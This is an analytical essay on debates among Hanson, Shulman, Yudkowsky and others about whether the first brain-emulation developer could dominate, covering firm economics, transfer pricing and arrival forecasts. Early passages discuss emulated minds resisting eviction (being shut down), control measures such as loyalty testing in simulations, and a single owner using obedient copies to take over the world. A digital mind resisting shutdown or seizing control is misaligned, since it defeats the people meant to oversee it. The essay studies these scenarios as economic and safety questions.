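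Shulman took the argument further in a post called *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, which starts from Hanson's scenario, where ems rent their computers and lose them when they can't pay. Suppose millions of copies of a programmer named Alice work in a Google data centre. Copies of Bob, who know a new programming language, then offer to do the work for less. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them, which would kill them, and other ems who expect the same fate might help them resist. For investors to keep their property, Shulman argues, whole families of copies must regularly submit to eviction. But if owners can secure that much obedience, one of them could also use obedient ems to take over the world.

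Hanson replied in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap* that people in poor societies have often accepted early death and extreme inequality, mostly without totalitarian rule. He also listed precautions owners could take, such as fitting hardware that disables an em's body when it is due for repossession, bringing in new versions slowly, and housing copies separately if they will become obsolete at the same time. Owners could also choose ems who had never revolted, even in simulated tests, and have an em shut down by other copies of itself.

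Shulman's argument weakens Hanson's claim that copies would be too quarrelsome for a cartel, because Hanson's scenario also needs a good deal of control. But the first developer would have no special advantage, since every owner could use the same methods. An em who leaves quietly when her lease ends also might not be willing to guard her employer's secrets when doing so would hurt her. Copies loyal to one another might even endanger the firm that made them, and Hanson's precautions are mostly meant to stop copies from uniting against their hardware's owners.

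### What shared values would cost

Hanson responded to the 2010 paper in October 2011, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agreed that creatures with the same values coordinate better, but thought the gain might be small and that keeping their values the same could require giving up a lot. Both evolution and human organisations tend to produce strong loyalty in small groups, such as teams, and much less in large ones, such as nations. He also suspected that people are already well adapted to loyal teamwork, so making them more loyal would reduce something else, such as mental agility.

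His strongest objection concerns learning. If a superorganism allows only brief copies of one central em, it loses much of what they learn on the job. If it lets them adapt to different jobs, it may have no easy way to merge their minds again. The em who is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. An owner could keep a saved state for each specialism and update it as the em learned, but would have to test each new state for loyalty. This would be hardest in a fast-moving field such as emulation research, where the developer also has the most to lose from a leak.

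Hanson also argued that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. Before copying herself, an em could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. This would require less of her than devotion to a group. In *The Age of Em* he predicts that ordinary ems would be comfortable making "spurs", copies that last a workday or less and cut costs by a factor of two or three. If he is right, any employer could reuse a worker's best state, and superorganisms would gain no advantage from doing so. If few people could tolerate being a spur, a developer with suitable ems would have an advantage until a rival found someone suitable to scan.

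Contracts are a weaker answer to Shulman's argument about profit because they limit copying only where someone enforces them. Hanson himself predicted that, without draconian enforcement worldwide, laws against cheap ems would lead to "a sprawling, unruly black market". Unlicensed copies could be just as hard to suppress. A superorganism's advantage over an ordinary firm would therefore be greatest where courts were weak or pirates could work from abroad.

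### Dominant people and dominant firms

Hanson conceded at the end of his 2011 post that, because training has some efficient scale, the workers in a given range of jobs might all be copies of one intensely trained em, and they would coordinate a little better as a result. *The Age of Em* goes further and describes a world in which ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins. Clans borrow money, bear legal liability and negotiate over pay as units, and discourage their members from competing with one another.

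A few clans could thus dominate em labour without any firm owning the emulation software. Hanson treats clans and firms as separate kinds of organisation. Clans buy into firms, and coalitions of clans compete for control of them. In a July 2000 message titled *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, he expected most of the first uploads to be corporate projects but, as in his 1994 article, gave the first-mover advantage to the uploads themselves. If one tax lawyer's copies did all the work in her market, they could bargain for high fees even while ten developers competed to sell them the software they ran on.

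Clan loyalty could even make it harder for a developer to keep secrets. Hanson expects nepotism within clans to be a worse problem than family nepotism is now, and thinks ems would need strong policies against it. For example, two rival developers might both employ copies of the best emulation engineer. If the copies trusted each other more than they trusted their employers, one firm's design could soon reach the other.

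## The case that rivals would keep up

Robin Hanson expected a future with many leaks, and an engineer's copies swapping designs would be only one of them. His post *Emulations Go Foom*, which Shulman answered in November 2008, describes an em industry in which the pioneer makes a fortune and competitors soon join it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post along with the arguments before and after it.

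### From the first investors to a market

In Hanson's scenario, exclusive rights to make an em that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. He thought society might therefore gain from a project with a 1 percent chance of success even if it cost about a trillion. But nobody would fund it at that price. Investors would keep only a small part of the gain, and no group with a trillion dollars would believe the project was feasible, because too many clever-sounding people make crazy claims. Once a 1 percent chance cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try.

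Groups could have reason to enter the race without expecting a monopoly. Paying $1 billion for a 1 percent chance of winning breaks even if the winner keeps $100 billion, which is 2 percent of a $5 trillion prize. Hanson thought groups would enter even if copycats were likely to profit more than the groups themselves.

Most projects would fail within a decade, since few investors tolerate ten years of losses, and the others would learn from their failures what not to try. Eventually one project would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative, though perhaps far too expensive to sell.

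The other projects might not be close to succeeding on their own. If fifty projects each had an independent 1 percent chance, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one succeeded, but only a 9 percent chance that two or more did. The pioneer would therefore usually succeed alone, and its rivals would have to catch up by learning from it. Hanson recognized that catching up could be slow if there were many workable approaches, because a rival using a different one would have to retool before it could copy the winner. But he couldn't imagine there being that many approaches, and he expected news of even a very expensive em to attract enormous investment. He found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. He doesn't show how he arrived at a year, so the figure needs evidence on how fast firms copy one another.

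The leader would spend its head start making ems cheaper, though Hanson also mentions hiring assassins or governments to slow the competition. He expected a few key insights to bring large savings, but many small improvements to bring most of the total. Luck matters less when the savings come from many small steps. Suppose all the possible shortcuts together would make an em a thousand times cheaper, and a typical project finds half of them. If there are only four equal shortcuts, each cuts the cost by a factor of 5.6, so a lucky project that finds three has an em 5.6 times cheaper than a rival that finds two. If there are a thousand, each saves about 0.7 percent. A project with similar luck finds about 516 where its rival finds 500, so its em is only about 10 percent cheaper.

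Differences in ability don't even out the way luck does. A project that found 600 of the thousand shortcuts because it had more or better researchers would have an em at half its rival's cost. Shulman's leader, with millions of copies at work, would be such a project. Small improvements therefore protect the followers from a lucky leader but not from one with a much larger research staff.

Hanson also doubted that one firm would win at every stage. The first to produce a faithful em might not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell might not be the first to reach much lower costs. Success would depend partly on managing thousands of production details and on relations with suppliers, distributors and regulators. The pioneer would have an advantage in cutting costs, since it could test shortcuts on a working em while rivals were still building theirs. Its lead would help less in winning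 over regulators and customers, which a rival with an established business might do better.

Once the market was established, its firms would use fast ems to improve emulation software, computer chips and the way em teams were organised. Hanson expected the resulting growth to spread through the whole economy. After the easy gains ran out, growth would settle at a new, faster rate.

### How much he concedes

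Hanson expected ems to cause much more inequality than computers had, though for similar reasons, such as differences in culture, marketing, regulation and technical standards. The leader might make many trillions of dollars more than its rivals, enough to make Bill Gates look like "a tribal chief proud of having more feathers in his cap". A leading nation might dominate the world as Britain did after it began the Industrial Revolution.

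A firm could make such a fortune without lasting dominance. If it were the only seller of cheap ems for a year, it might make a trillion dollars and then face ten competitors. Britain's position is likewise a precedent for a powerful country with many firms.

Hanson ruled out a leader so far ahead that it could take over the world, unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel. He added that self-interest would discourage the rich and powerful from wanton destruction, as it always had. Shulman replied that self-interest protects outsiders mainly because a ruler can trade with them or tax them. Once people's work was worth less than it cost to keep them alive, an abusive ruler would have little selfish reason to hold back. That is a serious objection to Hanson's reassurance about safety, but it doesn't affect his estimate of how close the rivals would be.

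### Companies that improve their own tools

Ten days before he published the scenario, Hanson proposed a general test for claims about runaway firms. *Fund UberTool?* asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist considering a strange business plan. In the plan, a company called UberTool has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It will keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its toolmakers more productive, until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

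Hanson argued that tools have always helped to make other tools. Sometimes a group of tools improves together unusually fast, but such bursts usually end soon, and he counted no more than three in human history that had greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy. If this feedback between tools favoured single firms, some company should already have used it to outgrow everyone else. Hanson couldn't recall any small team that had suddenly gained power by doing so.

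The nearest attempt Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people think, including the people who were designing better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

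Yudkowsky replied in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* that Engelbart's loop was too weak to test the idea. A word processor saves time on typing, but most of the work of writing happens in parts of the brain that it can't affect. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work was due to the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 percent would shrink to 2 percent. His team also produced only a small part of the technology it used. A group that creates 1 percent of the progress it depends on, and becomes 50 percent more productive, speeds up that progress by half a percent. There was also only one Engelbart, and his tools couldn't make other people as able as he was.

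An em developer would escape most of these limits because it could copy its researchers. No firm has ever owned a tool that could do its inventors' whole job, so the UberTool test is weak evidence against Shulman. It shows only that ordinary tools haven't let one firm pull far ahead of the rest of the economy.

Dependence on outsiders is a better argument for Hanson's side. In a 1999 essay, *Dreams of Autarky*, he complained that futurists imagine future groups as more self-sufficient than real ones are. In his account, a local takeover requires a small group that can keep producing advances without help from progress elsewhere, and those advances must be enough by themselves to overwhelm everyone else. An em developer could do much of its software research alone, but it would probably still buy its chips, scanners and electricity, and its suppliers could sell any improvements to its rivals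 too.

Yudkowsky answered that automation gives firms a reason to bring work in-house, since a process can't run at full speed while people still control some of its steps. Hanson replied that each firm might automate a different step and ship its output to the others. If he is right, a developer could fill its offices with ems and still depend on a chip maker that also supplied its competitors.

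### Earlier jumps in growth

Hanson also had a historical argument for expecting modest leads. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, he lists four past shifts to faster growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), an article in IEEE Spectrum, he writes that world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years, and that the most recent shift sped this up to about every 15 years. He expected the next shift to cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

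Each time a new way of growing appeared, those who adopted it gained on everyone else, but Hanson thought their advantage had shrunk with each shift. He suggested three reasons.

- **Knowledge spreads more easily.** Chimpanzees couldn't copy human inventions, so those inventions spread only as humans displaced other animals. Farmers and manufacturers could learn from one another, and their leads were far smaller.
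- **Economies depend on one another.** Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, because the region industrialised more or less as a unit. Western Europe gained more relative to everyone else.
- **Fewer generations fit into a doubling.** If a pioneer's advantage lasts for a fixed fraction of the economy's doubling time, it has fewer generations in which to outbreed its rivals when doublings are short.

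Hanson thought the argument about generations depended on how long a generation lasts. If a generation is 25 years, the economy took 36 generations to double in the farming era and takes less than one now. But an owner could copy an em many times in a month, so the trend could reverse. He considered the trends in knowledge and interdependence more robust.

The argument about knowledge has a weakness too. A commenter on the post pointed out that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, whereas a firm can keep its code on its own servers. Shulman made a similar point about ems, noting that companies often protect technical secrets for at least a few months. Hanson answered that he had never said secrets were impossible, only that human projects leak far more than humans did to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but it is a low standard, because a rival could learn a great deal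 from the leader and still learn it too late to keep up.

How far behind a rival can be and still catch up depends on the growth rate. A year is a short lead in an economy that doubles every 15 years, but a firm that doubled in size every month while its rivals stood still would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. Hanson forecasts a lead of about a year and a doubling time of a month or less, which are compatible only if the leader can't grow that fast by itself. His scenario gives some reasons to think it couldn't. The first em is expensive, the leader spends its early months making it cheaper, and fast growth begins only after many firms and customers have adopted the technology. Shulman disagrees about those early months, when he thinks the leader could already be using ems to speed up its own research.

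Yudkowsky objected to assuming that a historical pattern would continue after its causes changed. Every past improvement in computer chips, for example, depended on engineers whose brains ran at the same speed. He saw no reason to expect the old rate of progress to continue if much faster minds took over the work. Hanson estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that the historical series would not continue roughly as before. That much doubt seems reasonable with only four past shifts to learn from. The history makes a huge lead seem less likely, but it is little help in predicting whether a firm could stay a few months ahead in a market where a few months mattered.

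### Whether a race would become a war

Hanson developed his warning about self-fulfilling wars in *Total Tech Wars*. A side that believes its rival will settle for nothing less than total victory stops cooperating, suppresses internal dissent and puts every resource into growth or fighting, though it might not fire a shot for years. The war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it, because others then have to respond.

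Hanson argued that most rivalries take place under laws that protect property, and that the winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains. He wanted em firms to seek profits for their shareholders and let themselves depend on one another, as they would if they expected other firms to do the same. He also pointed to the many wasteful government projects that began as attempts to win technological races. He thought governments are bad at guessing which races they can win, and that they overestimate both the benefits of being first and the harm of letting others lead.

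Expectations could therefore affect the number of firms. A developer that trusted its rivals would trade with them, and its knowledge would spread. If it feared them, it would keep its methods secret and might gain the lead that everyone was afraid of.

Yudkowsky thought this depended on how steeply a technology progresses. If the slope is gentle, nobody can take everything, even if developers share nothing. If it is somewhat steep, one developer pulls ahead only when developers keep secrets. If it has cliffs, or sudden jumps, a single discovery can give one developer the option of taking over, whatever the others have shared before. He thought beliefs about war could be self-fulfilling only in the somewhat steep case. He put advanced nanotechnology in that category and AI among the cliffs. He thought the first ems would give their owner no special advantage if computers were so slow that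 the ems ran at a hundredth of human speed.

Hanson accepted that a technology could be unusually prone to a single winner, but wanted an argument that didn't rest on people's expectations. Readers of his blog, Overcoming Bias, tried to supply one. One commented that information technology gives pioneers larger advantages than most technologies do, because firms can patent it, copyright it, lock customers in or hide it on a server. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied by asking why these effects should be especially large for emulation. Nobody in the exchange offered much beyond general statements about software, and leaders in that industry often lose their place.

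James Miller suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky might be talking about different periods. Hanson was describing the time after the first ems, when he expected no group to become dominant, while Yudkowsky was describing the moment when some mind begins to improve itself explosively. If years separated these periods, both could be right, and a competitive em industry might exist for a while before something else ended it.

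### The competitive assumption in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book describes the em economy in far more detail than his 2008 post, but it gives little independent support to the view that rivals would keep up, because its forecast of subsistence wages assumes competing suppliers.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), though full of praise, makes the most pointed criticism of the book's reasoning. Hanson often assumes that a more competitive future will push people toward the best possible institutions, which the reviewer calls "a dangerous assumption for futurology". The reviewer compares him with John Watkins, an engineer who predicted in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q, and attributes that prediction to the same faith that inefficient things disappear. Hanson cites Watkins as a successful forecaster, but the reviewer judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions to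 be even somewhat correct. On Econlib, Bryan Caplan was harsher, writing that Hanson's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous", even granting that emulation works.

Hanson claims only limited accuracy for the book. He expects its analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10 percent when he allows that they might not.

The criticism also applies to his 2008 scenario. Investors there recognise a good bet once it costs a billion dollars, rivals retool when they see a better method, and the leader sells as soon as it is profitable. Real firms and governments are often slower or more frightened. A government might seize the first project, or a rival might spend two years defending an approach that had already failed. Such mistakes could lengthen the leader's head start, though the leader could make them too.

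Even if people did converge on efficient arrangements, the result might not be a competitive market. If adding a second developer of emulation software nearly doubles the total cost of developing it, the cheapest arrangement is for one developer to license its software to everyone. Firms could then compete to train ems, run them and sell their work, but they would all pay the same company for the code.

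## Whether a developer's own emulations would cost it less

A company that licensed emulation software to everyone could also run its own emulations to improve the software. If it paid less for these researchers than its rivals did, its lead would be cheaper to maintain. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about what this research would cost the company.

### Wholesale and retail

In the comments under Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Hanson called Shulman's claim that copied engineers would be cheaper than hired ones "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a firm becomes wealthy by selling a product for more than it costs to make, but anyone with wealth can pay for research, and a firm that is good at making emulations isn't necessarily good at making cheaper ones.

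Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had forgotten that ems would do the research, so whoever starts with the cheapest ems gets the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review opportunity cost, which is what an owner gives up by using a resource instead of selling or renting it to the highest bidder. Suppose an em costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $55. On Hanson's view, each hour the developer uses for its own research costs it $55, because a customer would have paid that much. A rival renting the same em also pays $55, so neither has cheaper researchers.

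Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't ignoring opportunity cost. He said the leading developers would get their ems "wholesale instead of retail", and that the advantage would snowball. Hanson replied that if buying wholesale from yourself were a big advantage, firms would form large cooperatives and buy everything from one another at wholesale prices. He said conglomerates in fact typically suffer from inefficient and inflexible internal pricing, and usually work better broken up unless they save a lot by making several products together.

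Shulman took Yudkowsky's side, but stressed that he was talking about the first project with cost-effective ems, not em firms in general. That project could improve its software by renting hardware and running ems on it, while everyone else had to hire people, so its research spending would earn a far higher return. This is clearly true as long as rivals can't use the project's ems, but Hanson was thinking of a market where they could rent them.

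### An example with numbers

Neither side gave figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose buyers will pay P = 100 − Q dollars for an em-hour when Q em-hours are on sale, and each em-hour costs $10 in hardware and power.

If many developers have equally good ems and hardware is plentiful, competition pushes the price of an em-hour down to $10. If the whole industry has hardware for only 30 em-hours, the price is $70. In both cases each developer is too small to affect the price, so it gives up the full market price on every hour it keeps for itself.

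A single developer, by contrast, can sell more only by lowering its price to everyone. Its revenue is Q(100 − Q), so its marginal revenue, the extra revenue from selling slightly more, is 100 − 2Q. It stops selling when this falls to $10, the cost of running an hour, at 45 hours and a price of $55. Selling a 46th hour would mean cutting the price to $54 and would add only $9 to revenue. If the developer runs that hour for its own research instead, it loses no sale that it wanted to make, so the hour costs it $10, while a rival would have to pay $55.

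Now suppose the lone developer has hardware for only 30 em-hours and sells them all at $70 each. If it keeps one for research, it can sell the other 29 at $71 each, and its revenue drops from $2,100 to $2,059. That is a loss of $41 for a full hour. For smaller amounts, the loss approaches $40 an hour, which is the marginal revenue at 30 hours.

| Sellers and hardware | What a rival pays for an em-hour | What one more em-hour in-house costs the developer |
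|---|---|---|
| Many sellers, plentiful hardware | $10 | $10 |
| Many sellers, hardware for 30 hours | $70 | $70 |
| One seller, plentiful hardware | $55 | $10 |
| One seller, hardware for 30 hours | $70 | $40 |

Hanson is right when developers compete, but Yudkowsky is right when one of them has market power. In that second case, Hanson is wrong to value the extra hour at $55, because to sell it at that price the monopolist would also have had to cut its price to everyone else.

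With fixed hardware, the discount shrinks as the developer does more research. If it keeps 15 of its 30 hours, the other 15 sell for $85 each, and keeping one more hour costs it about $70. If it keeps all 30, it gives up $2,100, an average of $70 an hour, which is the full retail price. Miller later imagined a firm in this position in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, where an artificial intelligence becomes the central component of a vast new economy. In a comment printed with the chapter, Hanson noted that the firm doesn't sell the intelligence. A commenter on Shulman's post had argued that keeping ems would also be slower. If 10,000 kinds of business could use them, the developer would have to build those businesses itself, while established firms could all start at once.

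The advantage can compound, as Yudkowsky said. Suppose research halves the hardware that an em needs. Each em-hour now costs $5, and the hardware that used to run 30 em-hours runs 60. The lone developer sells 47.5 of those hours at $52.50 each and has 12.5 left for research, at $5 each. The price to a rival has fallen by a quarter, from $70 to $52.50, while the developer's own cost has fallen from $40 to $5.

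The first developer would have no such advantage over a second developer with equally good ems. In the Cournot model, with plentiful hardware, each sells 30 hours and the price is $40. Outsiders pay that, but both developers run their own researchers for $10. If the second developer's ems cost $30 to run, the first does have cheaper researchers, but only because its software is better.

The wholesale advantage therefore helps to explain how a monopoly could persist, but not how one begins. A developer can get its ems for much less than the market price only if it is already the only seller, or one of very few. By Hanson's own forecast, the pioneer might be the only seller for up to a year, and during that time Yudkowsky would be right that its own ems would cost it less.

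### Double marginalisation

Accountants and economists call the problem of what one division of a firm should charge another "transfer pricing". The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the classic answer in 1956. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* summarises it as the market price or, if there is none, the marginal cost to the division that makes the item. Baldenius (2009), in *Internal Pricing*, adds that marginal cost includes opportunity cost when the firm also sells the item to outside buyers.

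In a competitive market this gives Hanson's answer, since the market price is the opportunity cost. Baldenius and Reichelstein (2006), in *External and Internal Pricing in Multidivisional Firms*, study the case where the supplying division has a monopoly. The outside price then includes a markup. If the firm charges its own divisions that price, they treat the markup as a real cost and buy too little. Economists call this double marginalisation, because the firm adds a second markup to the finished product.

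Suppose the lone developer's research department has a project that needs one em-hour and is worth $50. If the firm charges the department $55 for the hour, the department turns the project down. With plentiful hardware, the hour would have cost the firm $10, so the firm loses $40. With hardware for only 30 hours, an internal price of $70 would also lead the department to turn the project down, although giving up an outside sale to supply the hour would have cost the firm about $40. Baldenius and Reichelstein show that, with fixed capacity, the right internal price is the marginal revenue from outside sales. They also find that some discount for internal buyers always raises profit when capacity is short. When capacity is plentiful, the effect on profit is uncertain, because the selling division may respond to a discount by raising the outside price.

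This weakens Hanson's argument about cooperatives. Firms gain little by joining together to buy things that many suppliers already sell at cost, but they have reason to make an input themselves if they would otherwise have to pay a monopolist for it. Baldenius gives this as one motive for vertical integration, in which a firm takes over an earlier or later stage of its own production. Another is the risk that buying from outside will leak proprietary technology, and an em developer would have both motives.

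Hanson's remark about conglomerates has better support. According to Baldenius, a firm's head office seldom knows the marginal cost of each product. If it relies on the supplying division's figures, the division tends to inflate them, and if it lets the divisions negotiate, they waste effort haggling. Surveys that Baldenius and Reichelstein cite found that 30 to 45 percent of responding firms base internal prices on market prices. One survey found discounts of 5 to 40 percent, apparently larger for proprietary components such as microelectronic parts. The lone developer in the example would need a discount of 82 percent with plentiful hardware, or 43 percent with hardware for 30 hours. A large company could easily set too small a discount and so ration its own researchers. A single project that decided directly how many ems to put on research wouldn't need an internal price.

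The developer could also give outsiders the wholesale price by charging a large annual fee and then $10 an hour. The customer would use as many em-hours as were worth running, and the developer would take its profit through the fee. A bank or a law firm might well get such a contract, but a rival emulation project probably wouldn't, because cheap research would help it end the monopoly that made the fee possible.

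### Whether a rival could borrow the difference

A rival that pays $55 for what costs the leader $10 can still do the research if it can borrow the money. So Miller thought the leader's profits would give it no financial advantage over a rival that investors expected to earn a positive economic profit in the long term.

Economic profit is what a firm earns beyond what its resources would earn in their best alternative use. Miller's example was a choice between two projects that pay $20 and $22. An accountant would record a profit of $22 from the second, but the economic profit is $2.

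Miller's condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose that catching up costs the rival $10 billion and that success would bring it $40 billion in later profits. Lenders break even on average if the rival has a 25 percent chance of succeeding. If the leader pulls further ahead and that chance falls to 10 percent, lenders should expect to lose money. They should also expect a loss if the rival is certain to catch up but would then face a price war that left it with less than $10 billion. Capital markets can rescue a rival with good prospects, but Hanson and Shulman disagreed about how good those prospects would be.

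Shulman replies that a borrower could become too powerful to be made to repay, but this applies mainly to the leader. Courts could still enforce a loan to a follower hoping for a tenth of an ordinary market, and lenders could treat that follower like any other risky borrower.

If governments threatened to seize every em firm, though, each would have to pay for research out of its own money, which would favour a leader that was already selling ems. A follower that belonged to a rich business group might still be able to fund its research. Cestone and Fumagalli model such groups in *Winner-Picking or Cross-Subsidization* and show that a cash-poor firm becomes harder to keep out of a market once it joins a group. But in their model, a group may also respond to tougher competition by leaving the market instead of sending the firm money.

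Borrowing also takes time. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (2013), Miller saw a significant chance that an AI might go from human level to orders of magnitude smarter within days. He conceded that his analysis of AI firms' incentives was worthless to anyone who thought this sufficiently unlikely. His 2008 argument about ems is weak if such a jump is likely, since a rival could hardly raise $10 billion in a few days, let alone spend it.

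### Whether the leader would outbid its rivals

Michael Vassar, another commenter, thought the thing to look at was the supply of inputs, not money. Both firms would need skilled people and computers, which are in limited supply, and the leader could outbid its rival for them. He argued that early car makers couldn't have done this because the market for cars was small compared with the world's supply of steel and rubber. But the market for cheap, high-quality mental labour is so large that em firms could use up some of their inputs completely.

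Someone replied that a rival able to raise unlimited money quickly wouldn't be outbid. But a firm that can afford a high bid may have no reason to make one, as the same invented market shows. With plentiful hardware, the lone developer makes a profit of $45 on each of 45 hours, or $2,025. If an equal rival enters, each earns $900. Suppose the rival can enter only by buying the last available block of some special equipment. It will bid up to $900. The leader will bid up to $1,125, the profit it would lose by sharing the market, so it wins even though both can borrow freely.

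The result changes if there are two such blocks and either would be enough for a rival. To keep both rivals out, the leader would have to buy both blocks at $900 each, which would leave it with $225. It would earn about $506 if it let both rivals in. Vassar's argument therefore holds only for an input so scarce that the leader would earn more by buying the whole supply than by letting rivals in.

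Even then, much of the gain would go to whoever sold the input. Asmussen describes a standard result in business strategy research, that buying a resource gives a firm no advantage if it has to pay the resource's full economic value. In the case with one block, the leader keeps its monopoly, but after paying the equipment maker $900 it is left with $1,125, only $225 more than it would have earned by sharing the market.

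The leader would find it harder to corner the supply of engineers than the supply of computers. It could copy the engineers it had already scanned, so it would hire more mainly to keep them away from rivals, and they could resign. It could use every computer it bought. The leader might control most of the suitable computers for some months, but its high bids would also encourage chip makers to build more.

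## How far ahead the first developer would start

While the first developer is the only seller, it can get ems for much less than a rival would pay. How much it can do during this period depends on how many ems it can afford on its first day and how well its rivals have prepared. Both depend on which technology arrives last: computers, scanners or cell models.

### Computing last, or cell models last

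Suppose several developers have a scan and working cell models, but the computers needed to run one em cost $10 million a year. If computing halves in price every two years, the cost will fall to $100,000 a year after about 13 years, and everyone will have known the approximate date for a decade. The leader also won't suddenly gain many cheap researchers, because an em will then cost about as much as the engineer it would replace.

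A developer whose software needs 10 percent less computing than its rival's would reach the threshold about four months earlier, and one whose software needs half as much would reach it two years earlier. Having to wait for computers to improve therefore doesn't guarantee a short lead, but the wait gives the slower developer years to look for the same savings, with working ems to test them on.

Now suppose good scans and cheap computers come first, and an em costs only $100 a year to run when somebody completes the cell models. A budget of $10 million a year pays for 100,000 ems. In the growth model described earlier, plentiful hardware greatly widened the early gap between a leader and an equally equipped follower. Cheap computing makes a lead more powerful but not longer, since a rival that completes its own cell models can rent the same computers.

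Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the same problem for AI. They were responding to a common argument that cheap computers would soon lead to human-level AI, and then to an explosion of machine intelligence. Sandberg summarised their reply in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010): computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. They suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do in order, so ten thousand people working for one year probably couldn't achieve more than a thousand people working for ten years.

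If AI software turned out to be hard to write, the wait could be long, and computers would keep improving in the meantime. The first success would then come with a "hardware overhang", more computing power than one machine mind needs, and growth could be abrupt. If the software turned out to be easy, the first AI would arrive early, on the largest computer its makers could afford, and could multiply only as fast as new hardware appeared. Sandberg added that an overhang could also occur with brain emulations if neuroscience held them up. He suggested working harder on scanning and neuroscience so that enough computing power would arrive last.

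The slow, sequential research in this argument would also limit what the leader could do with its overhang. If ten thousand people can't speed up a series of experiments, a million copies may not speed it up much either.

A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gave another reason to expect a jump. Most technologies improve step by step because people design them, but emulation would copy a finished design from nature. The commenter compared this to picking the lock on a store of advanced machines, where better lockpicks produce nothing until the door opens. The comparison works best if half-finished emulations are useless. An em that ran but was too slow or too expensive to sell would be partial progress.

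### Sandberg's model of arrival

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, put rough numbers on the order of arrival. He generated 100,000 imaginary futures, drawing these inputs at random for each:

- The level of biological detail that an em needs, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons. This sets the computing requirement.
- A computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
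- A path for the price of computing, based on past data, that eventually levels off.
- A date within the next 30 years when serious work on scanning begins. The time to success comes from a bell curve centred on ten years.
- The time needed to learn how to turn scans into running models, counted from the same starting date but with a much wider spread.

An em arrives in each simulated future when all three technologies are ready. Sandberg ran the model on two sets of historical computing data and got quite different results.

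| | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Median arrival date, if ems arrive | 2064 | 2059 |
| Computing never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |

These dates are a forecast from 2014. In the main version, emulation arrives between 2053 and 2080 in half of the futures where it succeeds, and before 2040 in only 2.4 percent of them. The upper rows matter more for the first developer's lead. Using a different record of past computer performance was enough to make neuroscience, rather than computing, the most likely bottleneck.

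The model also estimates how suddenly ems would become affordable. Sandberg defines "overshoot" as the number of human-speed ems that $1 million could run on arrival, since he thinks an em would begin to compete with human workers at about $1 million. When computing comes last, overshoot is between 0.001 and 1. At 0.001, the first em costs $1 billion, and its cost would have to fall a thousandfold to reach that level. This would take about 20 years if the price of computing halved every two years.

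When scanning or neuroscience comes last, there may be no such delay. These futures cluster most densely at overshoots below 1,000, but a quarter have overshoots of at least several billion, and a tenth have at least 10^16. At 10^16, $1 million would pay for more than a million ems for every person alive. Sandberg questioned how seriously to take these extreme cases, which occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after computers have improved enormously.

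He also expected more warning if computing came last, because researchers could emulate small animals well before they could afford to emulate a human. If neuroscience came last, a breakthrough could surprise a public that had long ago stopped paying attention.

In Sandberg's 2014 model, brain emulation tends to arrive later in futures where computing power is the last requirement to be met. He attributes this partly to his assumption that research would start within 30 years, and partly to futures in which computing power only just becomes adequate before it levels off. A late arrival therefore doesn't reliably indicate spare hardware, which is hard to reconcile with the 2010 argument that linked a late arrival with a sudden jump.

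Sandberg says the model is in many ways a combination of his own guesses. It includes no rivals, so it can't be used to estimate how many months ahead the first developer would be. In the model, the first developer could start out unable to afford even one emulation, or able to afford far more than it could use.

### A slow and expensive first emulation

James Miller expected computing power to be scarce at the start. In *Billion Dollar Bots*, he argued that better hardware can make up for worse software, and that whoever built the first em would be sure of a place in history. Firms and rich people would therefore try to build one as soon as they could, even at a large loss, using all the computing power they could rent. He guessed that the first em might take ten seconds to think as much as a person does in one.

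At that speed, the thousand hours of computing in Hanson's $300 million rental example would yield only 100 hours of thinking, so each em-hour would cost $3 million. To compete with a worker who earns $50 an hour, an em would have to become 60,000 times cheaper. That would take about 32 years if computing halved in price every two years and nothing else improved. If developers also made the software a thousand times more efficient, as Hanson thought they might, it would take about 12 years.

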